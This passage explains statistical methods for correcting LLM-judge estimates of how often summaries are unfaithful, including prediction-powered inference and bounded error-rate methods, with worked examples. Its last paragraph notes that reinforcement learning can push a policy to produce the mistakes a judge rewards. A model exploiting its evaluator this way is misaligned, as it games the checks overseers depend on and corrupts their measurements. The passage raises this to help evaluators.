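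$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - J_j)$$

$J$ is the AI judge's verdict and $Y$ is the expert's, with 1 for an unfaithful summary and 0 for a faithful one. The first term is the judge's average verdict over $N$ summaries that no expert has read. The second is the judge's average error on the $n$ summaries that both the judge and an expert have judged.

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 summaries. Experts check 200 others and find 40 unfaithful. The judge flags 20 of those 40 and 2 of the faithful ones, for a total of 22, so it undercounts by 18 in 200, or 9 percentage points. Adding those 9 points to the judge's 12% gives a corrected estimate of 21%. Its standard error is about 2.3 points, compared with 2.8 for the 200 expert labels alone. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 310 expert labels.

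*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that correction can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed when the judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates.

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how the judge errs, but it assumes that the expert labels are right and that the summaries the experts label are a random sample from the same population as the rest. If experts check only contested summaries, the ordinary formula would give a biased result.

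Other methods estimate the judge's error rates directly. *Noisy but Valid* does this on a small labeled set, then uses the rates in a statistical test that limits the risk of a false positive result. Let TPR be the share of unfaithful summaries that the judge flags and FPR the share of faithful ones that it flags by mistake. The total share flagged, $q$, is $\text{TPR}\,\theta + \text{FPR}(1-\theta)$, so

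$$\theta = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the example, TPR is 20 out of 40, or 0.5, and FPR is 2 out of 160, which gives an estimate of 22%. But 40 unfaithful summaries are too few to measure TPR precisely. If the true TPR were 0.4, the estimate would be 28%, and if it were 0.6, the estimate would be 18%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this instability by bounding the judge's error rates. Their method finds the values of $\theta$, TPR and FPR that best fit all the labels, while keeping TPR and FPR each within a 75% credible interval calculated from the expert labels. In the example, this would keep TPR between about 0.41 and 0.59. More expert labels make the intervals narrower.

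In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of prediction-powered inference and similar methods. A version that estimated the error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than the best alternative's. The gains were largest with few human labels.

The estimate is somewhat biased if the true error rates lie outside the bounds. Shen and colleagues analyze a simpler version that fixes both rates in advance, and show that if the fixed values are wrong, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. When failures are rare, errors in FPR matter most. For example, if 20% of summaries are unfaithful, a small error in FPR shifts the estimate four times as much as an equal error in TPR. The method also assumes that the human labels are right, and uses them both to set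 the bounds and to fit the estimate.

Neither approach can correct an error that the experts share with the judge. Suppose another 10 of the 200 summaries are unfaithful, but the experts and the judge both pass them. The true rate in the sample is now 25%, but prediction-powered inference still gives 21%, because $Y - J$ is zero for all 10. More labels of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. This is a reason to build the trusted set from several annotation procedures, as Subbiah and colleagues did for their story summaries.

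The trusted sample also has to come from the policy under test. Reinforcement learning can make a policy produce more of the mistakes a judge rewards, so a correction based on an early version of the policy may be too small for a later one.
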